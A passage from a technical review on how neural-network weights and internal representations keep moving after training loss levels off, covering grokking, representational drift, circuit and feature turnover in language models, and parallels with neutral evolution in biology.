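This expression removes the stretching from ρ and keeps its orientation. Bocchi and colleagues showed that training does not change the expression's value, so the nearest solution at the start remains the nearest throughout. When they solved the equations for a student with six neurons and a teacher with three, the student ended at the predicted solution. Runs from other random starts ended at different zero-error solutions.

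These solutions all compute the same function. They form a 12-dimensional family because rotating the student's neurons among themselves leaves its output unchanged. The starting weights therefore determine the final weights but not the final behaviour. The result also provides little evidence about persistent noise, since the labels have no errors and the analysis assumes a very small learning rate.

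### Weight decay after memorisation

Weight decay can move the weights along a solution manifold without any noise. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains only on 1 + 1 = 2. From (−1, 1), the weights quickly move to about (0, 2), where the model fits the example but does not add other numbers correctly. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. Training error becomes very low within about 10 steps, while test error takes a few hundred.

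This is a small-scale version of grokking, the late improvement on test examples described earlier. Label noise could not produce it here because the curvature is the same everywhere along the line.

Musat proved that the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the weights approach it. The loss therefore keeps the weights close to the set, while weight decay moves them along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The proof assumes squared error, smooth activation functions, infinitesimal steps and very weak weight decay. Musat also proved that, for almost every choice of target outputs, the zero-loss set has no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself.

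To test this, Musat trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each update with the predicted direction. The two agreed most closely while test performance was improving.

Musat also simulated the first layer of a 512-neuron network learning addition modulo 37, using an equation derived from the theory. The simulation assumed that the second layer always fitted the training data exactly. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps but reached 100% after about 2,000. The embeddings, which are the weight vectors that represent the numbers, also formed circles, as they do in networks that grok this task. The simulation shows that movement at zero training loss is enough to produce both effects, but Musat imposed zero loss instead of letting training reach it.

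*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved a similar result for more general smooth losses. As weight decay becomes weaker, training separates into two phases. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, then move along the manifold over a time of about 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps. They approach points where no small movement along the manifold reduces their norm to first order, but they may not reach the solution with the smallest norm overall.

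Boursier and colleagues tested this by reconstructing a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, using a model that could represent any matrix of rank up to 10. They set the weight decay to 10⁻³ and the learning rate to 0.01. The training loss was close to zero within 100 steps, but the reconstruction still had large errors. Over roughly a million steps, weight decay shrank all but three of the singular values towards zero, and the reconstruction matched the true matrix.

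They say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot happen in regression without weight decay. In Blanc and colleagues' matrix experiment, label noise produced a delay between the training error reaching zero and the improvement on test data. If grokking means such a delayed improvement, the experiment suggests that it can happen without weight decay.

The theory does not cover classifiers that fit their training data perfectly under cross-entropy, because their loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. This excludes many of the networks in which researchers have observed grokking.

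### Large steps without noise

Gradient descent on the full training set can also move towards flatter solutions if the learning rate η is large enough. Where the curvature exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot the valley floor by more with each step. This growing oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions, as noise does, because the slope along the valley depends on the squared distance from the floor.

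MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, analyzed gradient descent near the flattest solutions, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is smallest. The weights oscillate in the steepest direction and settle in the other curved directions. They also move along the manifold of minima in a way that reduces the largest eigenvalue, at a speed proportional to the square of the oscillation's size.

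If h* is the largest eigenvalue at the flattest solutions, there are three cases:

| Learning rate | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 2/h* | The oscillation dies out and the weights settle before reaching the flattest solutions |
| Exactly 2/h* | The weights slowly converge to a flattest solution |
| Slightly above 2/h* | The weights alternate between two points on either side of a flattest solution |

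In the two-weight example, h* is 8, so the boundary learning rate is 0.25. At a rate of 0.2, small oscillations die out only where the curvature is below 10, which means u² is below ¼. The weights can therefore stop with a prediction for (1, 0) that is lower than the original 0.5 but still above zero. At 0.01, the whole ellipse is stable and this mechanism has no effect.

The theorem applies to squared error when training starts near the flattest solutions. It also requires the steepest direction to be distinct from the others and the shape of the loss to meet several technical conditions. MacDonald and Vidal showed that these conditions hold for deep matrix factorisation when the layers are wide enough and the target matrix has full rank and a distinct largest singular value. Even in that case, the flattest solutions form a continuous family, so reducing the largest eigenvalue does not determine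 a unique set of weights.

### How far the theory extends to large models

Language models cannot fit their training text exactly, so some gradient noise persists. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with different labels. They suggest that any data the model cannot fit exactly might have a similar effect, but they do not prove it.

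The argument is stronger for cross-entropy. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones and each example is new, the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Under this condition, Li and colleagues derived that training moves towards solutions where the Hessian's eigenvalues have a smaller sum. But Zhang and colleagues' measurements show that this proportionality can fail. Training may then not reduce any fixed quantity, as in an example Damian and colleagues constructed where minibatch SGD circulates forever.

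It is also uncertain how large the effect is. The extra term that label noise adds to the loss is proportional to the learning rate, so along a nearly flat direction its effect can easily be smaller than that of the loss's remaining slope. Large language models may not have reached a minimum, and they usually train with Adam, which none of these theorems covers. Learning-rate decay slows the noise-driven movement as sharply as it slows the approach to noise equilibrium, so most of the movement has to happen before the rate falls.

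Abundant data also limits the noise's effect on which function the model learns. On a small dataset, many functions fit every example, but plain SGD stops moving once it finds one. On a very large and varied dataset, the noise persists, but most of those functions no longer fit the data. With unlimited data, all solutions with the lowest possible cross-entropy make the same predictions on every kind of text that occurs in training. Noise could then affect only how the weights implement those predictions and how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

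## What happens to internal representations while the weights move?

A network's internal activity can change a great deal while its outputs stay almost the same. In small networks that have finished learning, continued SGD slowly rotates the hidden activity at random. In some, it also changes the similarity between hidden responses to different inputs. In language models, attention heads, neurons and other internal features gain and lose roles long after accuracy on a task has levelled off. However, the overall loss is usually still falling at the time, so some of this change is probably further learning.

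### Drift in animal brains

Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded the same neurons for weeks in the mouse piriform cortex, which processes smells. Each day's activity was enough to identify the odour, but a linear classifier trained on the first day's responses performed close to chance after 32 days. Responses to familiar odours changed more slowly. Ziv and colleagues (2013) found similar turnover in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly explored the same place. The active cells on any two days overlapped by only about 15–25%, but the shared cells kept responding to the same locations.

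Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for changes in internal representations that leave performance stable. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) separates drift from learning and forgetting, which change performance, and from fluctuations that return to an average. It takes measurements over long periods to tell drift from these fluctuations.

### Random rotation in a linear network

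In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated how fast representations drift in the linear model of the olfactory system described earlier. Their network turns an input x into a hidden representation Ux and then into an output WUx, and learns to reproduce x. Each training step uses one new example and applies weight decay with coefficient γ.

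The gradient noise here comes from weight decay, because without it the network could reproduce every input exactly. Weight decay shrinks the output slightly. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the trained network outputs (1 − γ)x, which leaves an error of γx on every example. The gradients from these errors balance weight decay on average but not on any single example.

This noise pushes the weights off the solution manifold, and the variance of these displacements settles at a value proportional to ηγ², where η is the learning rate. On the manifold, the gradient has no component along it. Slightly off the manifold, it has a small one, proportional to γ and to the displacement, which rotates the hidden representations in a random direction. For Gaussian inputs with n independent components of variance 1, a representation diffuses at the rate

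D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

and after k steps, the average cosine similarity between its current and original directions is about exp(−Dk). With three inputs and both η and γ at 0.1, the similarity halves in about 10 million steps. Halving the weight decay makes this about 17 times slower.

Cutting the learning rate tenfold slows the rotation a thousandfold, compared with a hundredfold in ordinary diffusion, because it both shortens the steps and keeps the weights closer to the manifold. The formula closely matched simulations of more than 10,000 copies of a trained network, all started from the same point.

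### Why frequent stimuli move more slowly

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then made one stimulus more common by presenting it with probability α and drawing the other examples at random as before. For a network with many inputs and α = ½, their formulas imply that the frequent stimulus's representation diffuses at about 46% of the rate of the others. The variance of its length is also a tenth as large. They attribute this to the gradient, which tends to preserve the responses to frequent stimuli.

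The representation of the frequent stimulus drifts slowly only in comparison with the others. As α rises, the other stimuli become rarer, weight decay leaves larger errors on them, and every representation diffuses faster per training step. At α = ½, even the frequent stimulus's representation diffuses about 3.7 times as fast as at α = 0. The model therefore reproduces the difference in drift between familiar and unfamiliar odours in mice, but does not predict that repeating a stimulus slows the drift of its own representation.

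### Noise from stimuli the network ignores

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) extended the analysis to four networks. Two use Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The third is a linear autoencoder, trained by SGD to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. The fourth is a two-layer linear network, trained by SGD with weight decay to reproduce a given linear mapping.

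The simplest case uses Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that learns the m directions in which n-dimensional inputs vary most. The network represents these directions and ignores the rest. At a solution with weights W, an example changes the weights by

ΔW = ηWx_r x_iᵀ

where x_r is the relevant part of the input and x_i the ignored part. If either part is missing, nothing changes. If both are present, the ignored part disturbs the weights that represent the relevant part. Over many examples, these disturbances rotate the representations at random while the network keeps representing the same m directions.

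If the relevant directions have variance 1 and each ignored direction has a small variance q, the diffusion rate is approximately

η³q²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

so doubling the variance of the ignored stimuli makes the drift four times as fast. The same formula holds for the other Hebbian network. For the autoencoder, the rate is a quarter as large, with m as the width of its hidden layer.

The effect can be much weaker in the supervised network, which drifts even without ignored stimuli. If the mapping uses k of the n input directions with equal strength, the drift rate is proportional to k + 2 + (n − k)q/2. With n = 50, k = 10 and q = 0.1, the ignored stimuli speed up the drift by only about 17%.

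Biological synapses also change at random for reasons unrelated to learning. To compare this noise with the noise from learning, Pashakhanloo added independent Gaussian noise with variance ησ² to every weight at each step of Oja's rule.

| | Noise from learning | Independent synaptic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rate of a representation | η³q²(m − 1)(n − m)/8 | ησ²(m − 1)/4 |
| Direction of rotation | Generally faster in some directions than in others | Equally fast in all directions |
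| Effect of adding outputs | Rate rises, then falls to zero when m = n | Rate keeps rising |

Adding outputs gives the representations more room to rotate, but it leaves fewer ignored directions to cause learning noise. With 20 inputs, the formula for learning noise therefore peaks at 10 or 11 outputs. In simulations on handwritten digits, reduced to their 20 main components, the rate also rose and then fell to zero. With strong enough synaptic noise, the rate kept rising with the number of outputs.

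Even weak synaptic noise can dominate. With η = 0.01, q = 0.1 and two ignored directions, the two sources contribute equally when σ is 0.001, which corresponds to a random change of about 0.0001 per weight at each step. Pashakhanloo found no animal experiments that specifically examined the effect of task-irrelevant stimuli, so the predicted difference remains untested in brains.

### When the similarities between stimuli change

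A rotation changes which neurons respond to a stimulus, but it preserves the inner products between the responses to different stimuli. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often use a table of these inner products, the representational similarity matrix, to compare networks. In the linear networks, this matrix stays the same apart from small fluctuations, while the responses of individual neurons drift.

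Pashakhanloo found the same stability in a nonlinear network that learned to output a position on a ring from an input that also contained irrelevant noise. Each hidden neuron came to respond to one part of the ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million training steps, the neurons' preferred positions changed, but the similarity matrix stayed stable. The responses drifted faster when the irrelevant noise varied more.

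However, the matrix isn't always stable. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) explains why with an autoencoder that has two inputs and four ReLU neurons. The neurons' incoming weight vectors point 90° apart. Two opposite neurons together transmit the input's whole component along their shared axis, because one responds when the component is positive and the other when it is negative. Two perpendicular axes are enough to reconstruct any input, so the four incoming weight vectors can rotate together by any angle φ, along with the outgoing weights, without changing the output.

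The inner product between the representations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) does change with φ. At φ = 0, each input activates a different neuron, so the inner product is 0. At φ = 45°, each input activates two neurons at a strength of about 0.71, and the two inputs share one of these neurons, so the inner product is 0.5. The network reconstructs its input equally well at both angles.

This rotation preserves the function here because the network treats every input direction alike. It would change the output for most other functions, so it is not a parameter symmetry of ReLU networks in general. Particular weight settings can allow extra ways like this to change the weights without changing the function.

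To see whether training uses this freedom, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained such networks on Gaussian inputs using SGD with weight decay. The four neurons spread out evenly, as in the example, and then kept rotating, and the similarity matrix kept changing with them. In a network with three inputs and six neurons, three groups of similarities varied over time.

Wider networks should be less affected. If n neurons spread out evenly around the circle, and n is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity between two inputs varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n) as the neurons rotate. This limit is 0.5 for 4 neurons and about 0.025 for 16. However, training can reduce the effective number of neurons. When gradient noise was strong, 15 neurons merged into four groups, much as in the stochastic collapse described earlier, and the similarity matrix kept changing afterwards. In separate runs with weak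 gradient noise, a penalty on activity left only four neurons active, and the similarities differed between runs.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten character. The similarity between the responses to two copies 25° apart depended strongly on where the neurons' preferred angles fell (a correlation of 0.76), but the reconstruction loss did not (0.03). This shows that separately trained networks can differ in these similarities and still perform equally well, but not that the similarities drift over time within one network trained on images. The argument also depends on a symmetry in the data and the task, and few realistic tasks treat all rotations of an image alike.

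### Circuits whose parts change

Researchers often study circuits in language models. A circuit is a small set of components that can reproduce most of the model's performance on a task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits for four simple tasks from checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary".

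Performance on these tasks mostly stayed level once the models had learned them, but the attention heads responsible kept changing. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, raised the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it.

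The underlying algorithm changed much less. For the John-and-Mary task, Tigges and colleagues identified three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. They then measured what share of each step depended on the expected type of head. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and it did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, although the smallest used a slightly different set of heads.

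This turnover differs from the exchange of interchangeable neurons discussed earlier. Reordering the heads within a layer is a symmetry, but a role that moves from layer 5 to layer 11 goes to a component with different inputs. The model then has to implement the computation differently, even if the steps remain the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to compensate for a failing component may help keep its performance stable, but they did not test this.

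Individual neurons can change roles too. *Representational drift in a code model* tracks which neurons OpenCoder depends on for particular elements of a programming language, such as the keyword "for". The loss on these elements reaches its lowest level within the first 4% of training, but the neurons responsible for them keep changing, even as the model comes to depend more on whichever neurons currently have the role. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant, so changes in the learning rate did not cause this turnover.

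The paper also cites work on a 7-billion-weight language model in which the 1% of neurons most important for a set of facts changed between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. In other cited work, the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia shrank from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen. This steady reduction suggests directed change rather than a random exchange of roles.

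### Following features across checkpoints

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers get an idea of its meaning from the inputs that activate it. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a feature found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at another.

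Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked internal representations during training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. In a crosscoder, a feature has the same activation at every checkpoint but can have a different direction at each. They applied it to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the smaller model, most feature directions turned so sharply around step 1,000 that the old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. The directions then rotated slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those from just after the turn.

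Most features in this model also lasted once they formed, usually appearing in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most 66% of all checkpoints. If it appeared in more than 60%, it lasted for almost all the rest of training.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of a series of checkpoints, starting each autoencoder from the previous one. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the directions of features kept moving after the features' meanings had become stable, and settled only late in training. The falling learning rate could explain at least part of this settling.

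In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and matched features across checkpoints by the inputs that activated them. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold during the first 1,000 steps. Only about 50 features in each of two Pythia models met the study's criterion for long-term stability, and most of these already existed by step 1,000. By then, the inputs that activated them were largely fixed, but their directions were still very different from their final ones.

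These studies disagree about how long features typically last, partly because of their methods. A crosscoder gives each feature one set of activations for all checkpoints, which makes features more likely to appear to persist. Separate autoencoders can divide the same activity into features in different ways, so some of the apparent turnover may come from the autoencoders rather than the language model. The slower change in direction is more convincing because it appeared with all three methods.

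In the model with 160 million weights, Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions of the 51 stable features with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). The later layers depend on the current directions, so a feature can rotate without raising the loss only if the weights that use it change as well.

### Drift or further learning?

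The linear networks satisfy the strict definition of representational drift because their loss has levelled off and their data do not change. The evidence of a plateau is weaker in the language-model studies. The loss of the Pythia model with 160 million weights was still above 5 at step 1,000 and later fell to about 2.9, so most of the slow rotation in its features happened while the model was improving.

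Accuracy on a single task can level off much earlier than the overall loss. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject–verb agreement in three language models with about a billion weights each. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed stable until 286 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion.

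Bayazit and colleagues then used crosscoders to estimate how much each feature contributed to the correct answer at different checkpoints. Many of the important features were specific to either the 4-billion-token or the 286-billion-token Pythia checkpoint. For example, a feature that detects prepositions had 1% of its total effect at the earlier checkpoint and 99% at the later one. In general, more abstract grammatical features replaced detectors for particular word fragments. In the multilingual model BLOOM, the languages shared more of their important features by the end of training, especially those written in the Latin alphabet.

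Such consistent changes look more like learning than a random walk. Accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes more confident or handles other text better. Learning something new could also change the components that an older task uses without changing performance on that task. This could explain some of the turnover in OpenCoder, where the loss on one programming construct had levelled off but the model was still training on everything else.

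Sometimes the model's behaviour changes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes earlier work in which a model first learned to use information in its prompt, then came to rely on knowledge stored in its weights instead, while the training loss was still falling. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high scores, changes behaviour deliberately. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the overlap between the features active before and after such training fell to 0.716, measured as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It calls this 28% turnover, but if the two sets are the same size, each contains about 83% of the other's features.

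A more direct test would be to keep training a language model at a constant learning rate after its overall loss has levelled off, and track both its features and its weights. If the features kept changing while the model's predictions on a wide range of text stayed the same, further learning would be a much less likely explanation.

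## How closely does this resemble neutral evolution?

Training closely resembles neutral evolution in having many equivalent solutions, but less so in how it moves among them. Organisms with different genes can have the same traits, just as networks with different weights can compute the same function, and small changes often connect the alternatives. But mutations occur whether or not they affect fitness, while gradient noise is zero along continuous symmetry directions. Adding independent random noise to every weight resembles neutral mutation more closely than SGD does.

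### Neutral theory and neutral networks

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic changes that accumulate in evolution are neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness (roughly, the expected number of surviving offspring). These changes spread by chance, a process called genetic drift. Harmful mutations also occur, but selection usually removes them.

In a simple model population with a fixed number N of asexual individuals, a new neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to everyone, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. If each individual acquires a neutral mutation with probability u per generation, an average of Nu new mutations appear each generation and u of them eventually spread to everyone, so the population size cancels out. With u = 0.001, a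 population of a thousand and a population of a million both accumulate about one neutral change per thousand generations.

Biologists call a genetic sequence a genotype and the trait it produces a phenotype. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same phenotype and are linked by single mutations. In the standard example, RNA, the genotype is a string written in four chemical letters, and the phenotype is the shape the string folds into as some of its letters pair up. Many different strings fold into the same shape.

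Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018) review such models in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects*. Most genotypes typically produce one of a few common phenotypes. The neutral networks of these phenotypes extend so far that two genotypes with the same phenotype can be about as different as two genotypes picked at random.

### Where a population settles

Some genotypes in a neutral network tolerate mutation better than others because more of their possible mutations are neutral. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999) worked out how this affects an evolving population.

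Their model has M individuals, each with a sequence of L letters from an alphabet of A letters. Everyone on the neutral network has the same fitness, and everyone off it has a much lower one. Each generation, the model draws M parents at random in proportion to fitness. Each offspring then mutates with probability μ, which changes one randomly chosen letter to another. A genotype therefore has L(A − 1) possible mutants. If d of them are neutral, its offspring stay on the neutral network with probability

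1 − μ(1 − d/(L(A − 1)))

In a very large population, genotypes with more neutral neighbours lose fewer offspring, so their share grows. They also send surviving mutants to their neighbours. At equilibrium, the share P of the population at each genotype s satisfies

ρP(s) = sum of P(t) over the neutral neighbours t of s

with the same number ρ for every genotype. The shares are the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring genotypes and a 0 for every other pair. The eigenvalue ρ is the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. Neither depends on the mutation rate or on how much fitter the neutral network is than its surroundings.

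When a population is small enough that Mμ is far below 1, a new mutation either disappears or takes over before the next one arises, so the whole population usually has a single genotype. A harmful mutant dies out and leaves the population where it was, but a neutral mutant may take over and move it to a neighbouring genotype. The reverse move is equally likely, so over time the population spends equal time at every genotype and gains no extra robustness.

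### A neutral network of four genotypes

Suppose genotypes are strings of three binary digits, and only 000, 100, 010 and 001 are functional. The genotype 000 has three neutral neighbours, and each of the others has one, which is 000. The average number of neutral neighbours is 1.5.

Let c be the share of a large population at 000, and e the share at each of the other three genotypes. The equilibrium equations are ρc = 3e and ρe = c. Substituting one into the other gives ρ² = 3, so ρ is about 1.73 and c is about 1.73 times e. Since the shares add to 1, 37% of the population is at 000 and 21% at each of the others.

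Genotype 000 becomes more common because all of its offspring survive, while some offspring of the other genotypes do not. If the population starts evenly spread and 30% of offspring mutate, 20% of the offspring of each of the other genotypes are non-functional. The share at 000 therefore rises from 25% to 29% in one generation and continues towards 37%.

*Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate more quickly* (2012) shows that four genotypes of this length can form a connected neutral network in three ways. The table gives the average number of neutral neighbours for each.

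| Shape | Small population | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, such as 000–100–110–111 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| Star, as in the example | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| Square, such as 000–100–110–010 | 2 | 2 |

The chain and the star have the same average number of neutral neighbours when all genotypes count equally, but a large population becomes more robust on the star than on the chain. On the square, every genotype has two neutral neighbours, so a population can't become more robust by concentrating on particular genotypes.

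### Tests on RNA and proteins

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters that had to fold into a particular shape. They found all 51,028 sequences in one neutral network. Of the 54 possible mutations of each sequence, an average of 12.0 were neutral, ranging from 1 to 24. Based on the leading eigenvalue, they predicted an average of 15.7 for a large population, 31% higher.

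Simulated populations of 10,000 molecules reached the predicted value whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. In further runs with populations from 20 to 10,000 and several mutation rates, the average number of neutral neighbours depended only on Mμ, the population size times the mutation rate. The average was close to 12.0 when Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 when Mμ was above about 500.

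In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) found the same effect in the laboratory. They evolved an enzyme from the cytochrome P450 family, keeping only mutants with at least 75% of the original activity. In each of 22 separate lineages, they tested one mutant per generation and kept the old sequence if the mutant failed. In a larger population, they tested 435 mutants per generation and kept all that worked.

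When Bloom and colleagues randomly mutated the final proteins, 50% of mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence lineages. Proteins from the large population were also more stable. There was only one large population, although the theory predicts that large populations behave almost deterministically. Bloom and colleagues estimate that Nμ, where N is the effective population size and μ is the mutation rate per protein, is 10 to 100 for typical bacterial proteins and probably much higher for many viruses. In humans and other multicellular organisms, Nμ is probably too small for this effect.

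Altenberg (2015) proved in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* that large populations become more robust than average if mutations are equally likely in both directions, genotypes off the neutral network have zero fitness, and robustness varies between genotypes. If mutation favours genotypes with few neutral neighbours, a population can end up less robust than average.

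*Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* considers sequences that are each functional with a fixed probability. When these sequences are very long, every genotype in the neutral network has nearly the same number of neutral neighbours, so little extra mutational robustness evolves.

### Different gene circuits with the same function

Gene circuits, in which genes switch one another on or off, are a closer biological analogue of artificial neural networks than RNA is. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) modelled these circuits in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*. A matrix of weights specifies how strongly each gene affects every other gene, and a sigmoid function of the combined inputs determines each gene's next level of activity. This is essentially a small recurrent neural network. A circuit counts as viable if it turns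 a given starting pattern of activity into a given final pattern.

For circuits with five genes and six or seven interactions, 37,338 of about 63 million possible circuits were viable. A random walk through viable circuits, changing one interaction at a time, reached all 37,338. Some very sparse circuits were isolated, but in larger and denser cases almost every viable circuit belonged to one connected set.

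In a sample of 20-gene circuits, robustness (the share of single changes that preserved the final pattern) ranged from 0.3% to 98%. Large populations of 40-gene circuits evolved about three times the average robustness.

Biologists call this kind of change in organisms developmental system drift. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, define it as divergence in the genetic basis of a shared trait while the trait stays the same. They conclude from recent work that it may be pervasive. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* describes an example in a scuttle fly. The mother supplies the embryo with different signals than related flies do, and changes in the strength of interactions between the embryo's genes compensate for the difference. Similarly, in the two-weight model, doubling w compensates for halving u.

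In simulations of system drift, as in studies of late training, it is difficult to make sure that improvement has stopped. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* simulated the gene networks that control growing tissue in plants. It took eight populations whose fitness had levelled off, made five copies of each, and let them evolve for another 50,000 generations. The copies of two populations still improved noticeably, so the study excluded them. In the rest, fitness stayed level while the regulatory mechanisms kept changing.

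The closest parallel to parameter symmetries comes from Schiffman and Ralph (2021), who treat an organism as a system of linear differential equations in *System drift and speciation*. The environment is the input and the phenotype is the output. In standard notation, such a system has the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bz, y = Cx

where x is the internal state, z the input and y the output. Replacing A, B and C with MAM⁻¹, MB and CM⁻¹ leaves the relationship between input and output unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The value and output matrices of an attention head have the same kind of freedom. Schiffman and Ralph use an exact description of all equivalent systems to study how genetic drift moves a population among them.

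Two populations that drift apart in this way may produce unfit hybrids. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model of developmental system drift* (2019) finds that such incompatibilities build up between isolated populations even while selection keeps the phenotype the same. In the two-weight model, for example, the settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give a product of 1, but a hybrid with the first weight from one and the second from the other has a product of 4 or ¼. Averaging separately trained networks can fail for a similar reason.

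### Existing comparisons with machine learning

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) borrow terms from biology in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. Their parameter–function map links each weight setting to the function it computes, as a genotype–phenotype map links each genotype to its traits. They use "neutral space" for the set of all weight settings that compute the same function.

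A neutral space can be larger than a symmetry orbit, because weight settings that no symmetry connects can still compute the same function. For image classifiers, Zhang, Reid and colleagues also define a network's function only by the labels it assigns to a particular set of images, so two settings in the same neutral space can have different losses. In one of their MNIST experiments, the cross-entropy loss kept falling after the network reached zero training error, while the labels stayed the same.

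Zhang, Reid and colleagues also draw on an evolutionary idea called the arrival of the frequent. Evolution tends to find common phenotypes first, even if rarer ones would be fitter, because many genotypes produce the common ones. They cite experiments in which SGD similarly reached each function with roughly the probability expected from the volume of its neutral space. This comparison concerns which function training finds, not how the weights move afterward.

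In another experiment, they trained the MNIST network to zero training error, then rescaled its weights by a factor of 5.9 without changing its function. This made the loss much more sharply curved. Further SGD briefly changed the function, then returned the network to almost the same function with much lower curvature. SGD therefore doesn't treat all weight settings that compute the same function alike.

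Biologists associate a flat fitness peak with tolerance of neutral drift, which redundancy can provide. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) suggest that flat minima of the loss likewise reflect redundant features, and not necessarily better generalisation.

Kucharavy and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on eight of the ten digits. Networks at flatter minima coped better with corrupted images but did not generalise better to the other two digits. However, the researchers had used dropout and smaller minibatches to reach the flatter minima, and dropout could have made the networks tolerant of corruption directly.

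A simple evolutionary algorithm that tries many small random changes to the weights and keeps the best one provably approximates SGD. As the number of trials grows, the best change approaches the gradient step. But the proof requires a nonzero gradient, so it doesn't cover movement along exactly flat directions.

### Point by point

The table compares neutral evolution with SGD and with gradient descent that adds independent random noise to every weight.

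| | Neutral evolution | SGD | Gradient descent with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Discrete genotypes | Continuous weights | Continuous weights |
| What moves | A population | One weight setting | One weight setting |
| Source of randomness | Mutation and chance in reproduction | Choice of minibatch | Random numbers unrelated to the loss |
| Noise along a continuous symmetry | No continuous symmetry, but neutral mutations occur freely | None | As strong as in any other direction |

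A mutation either changes a letter in a genetic sequence or doesn't, whereas a weight can change by any amount, so the boundary between flat and nearly flat depends on a tolerance. This difference matters less than it might seem, because biology has a similar grey area. Genetic drift can outweigh selection when a mutation only slightly affects fitness, just as training noise can outweigh a very gentle slope.

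Equivalent solutions can also be disconnected in both systems. In the RNA example, single mutations cannot turn a G–C pair into a C–G pair without breaking the pair. The target shape has six pairs, so the sequences that could form it fall into 2⁶ = 64 separate sets. Reordering a neural network's neurons similarly gives separate copies of a solution, unless the network has a spare neuron that allows a path between them.

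A training run has only one weight setting at a time, so its closest biological counterpart is a population too small to hold more than one genotype, such as Bloom and colleagues' single-sequence lineages. If SGD behaved like neutral mutation, it would therefore not gain the extra robustness that large populations evolve.

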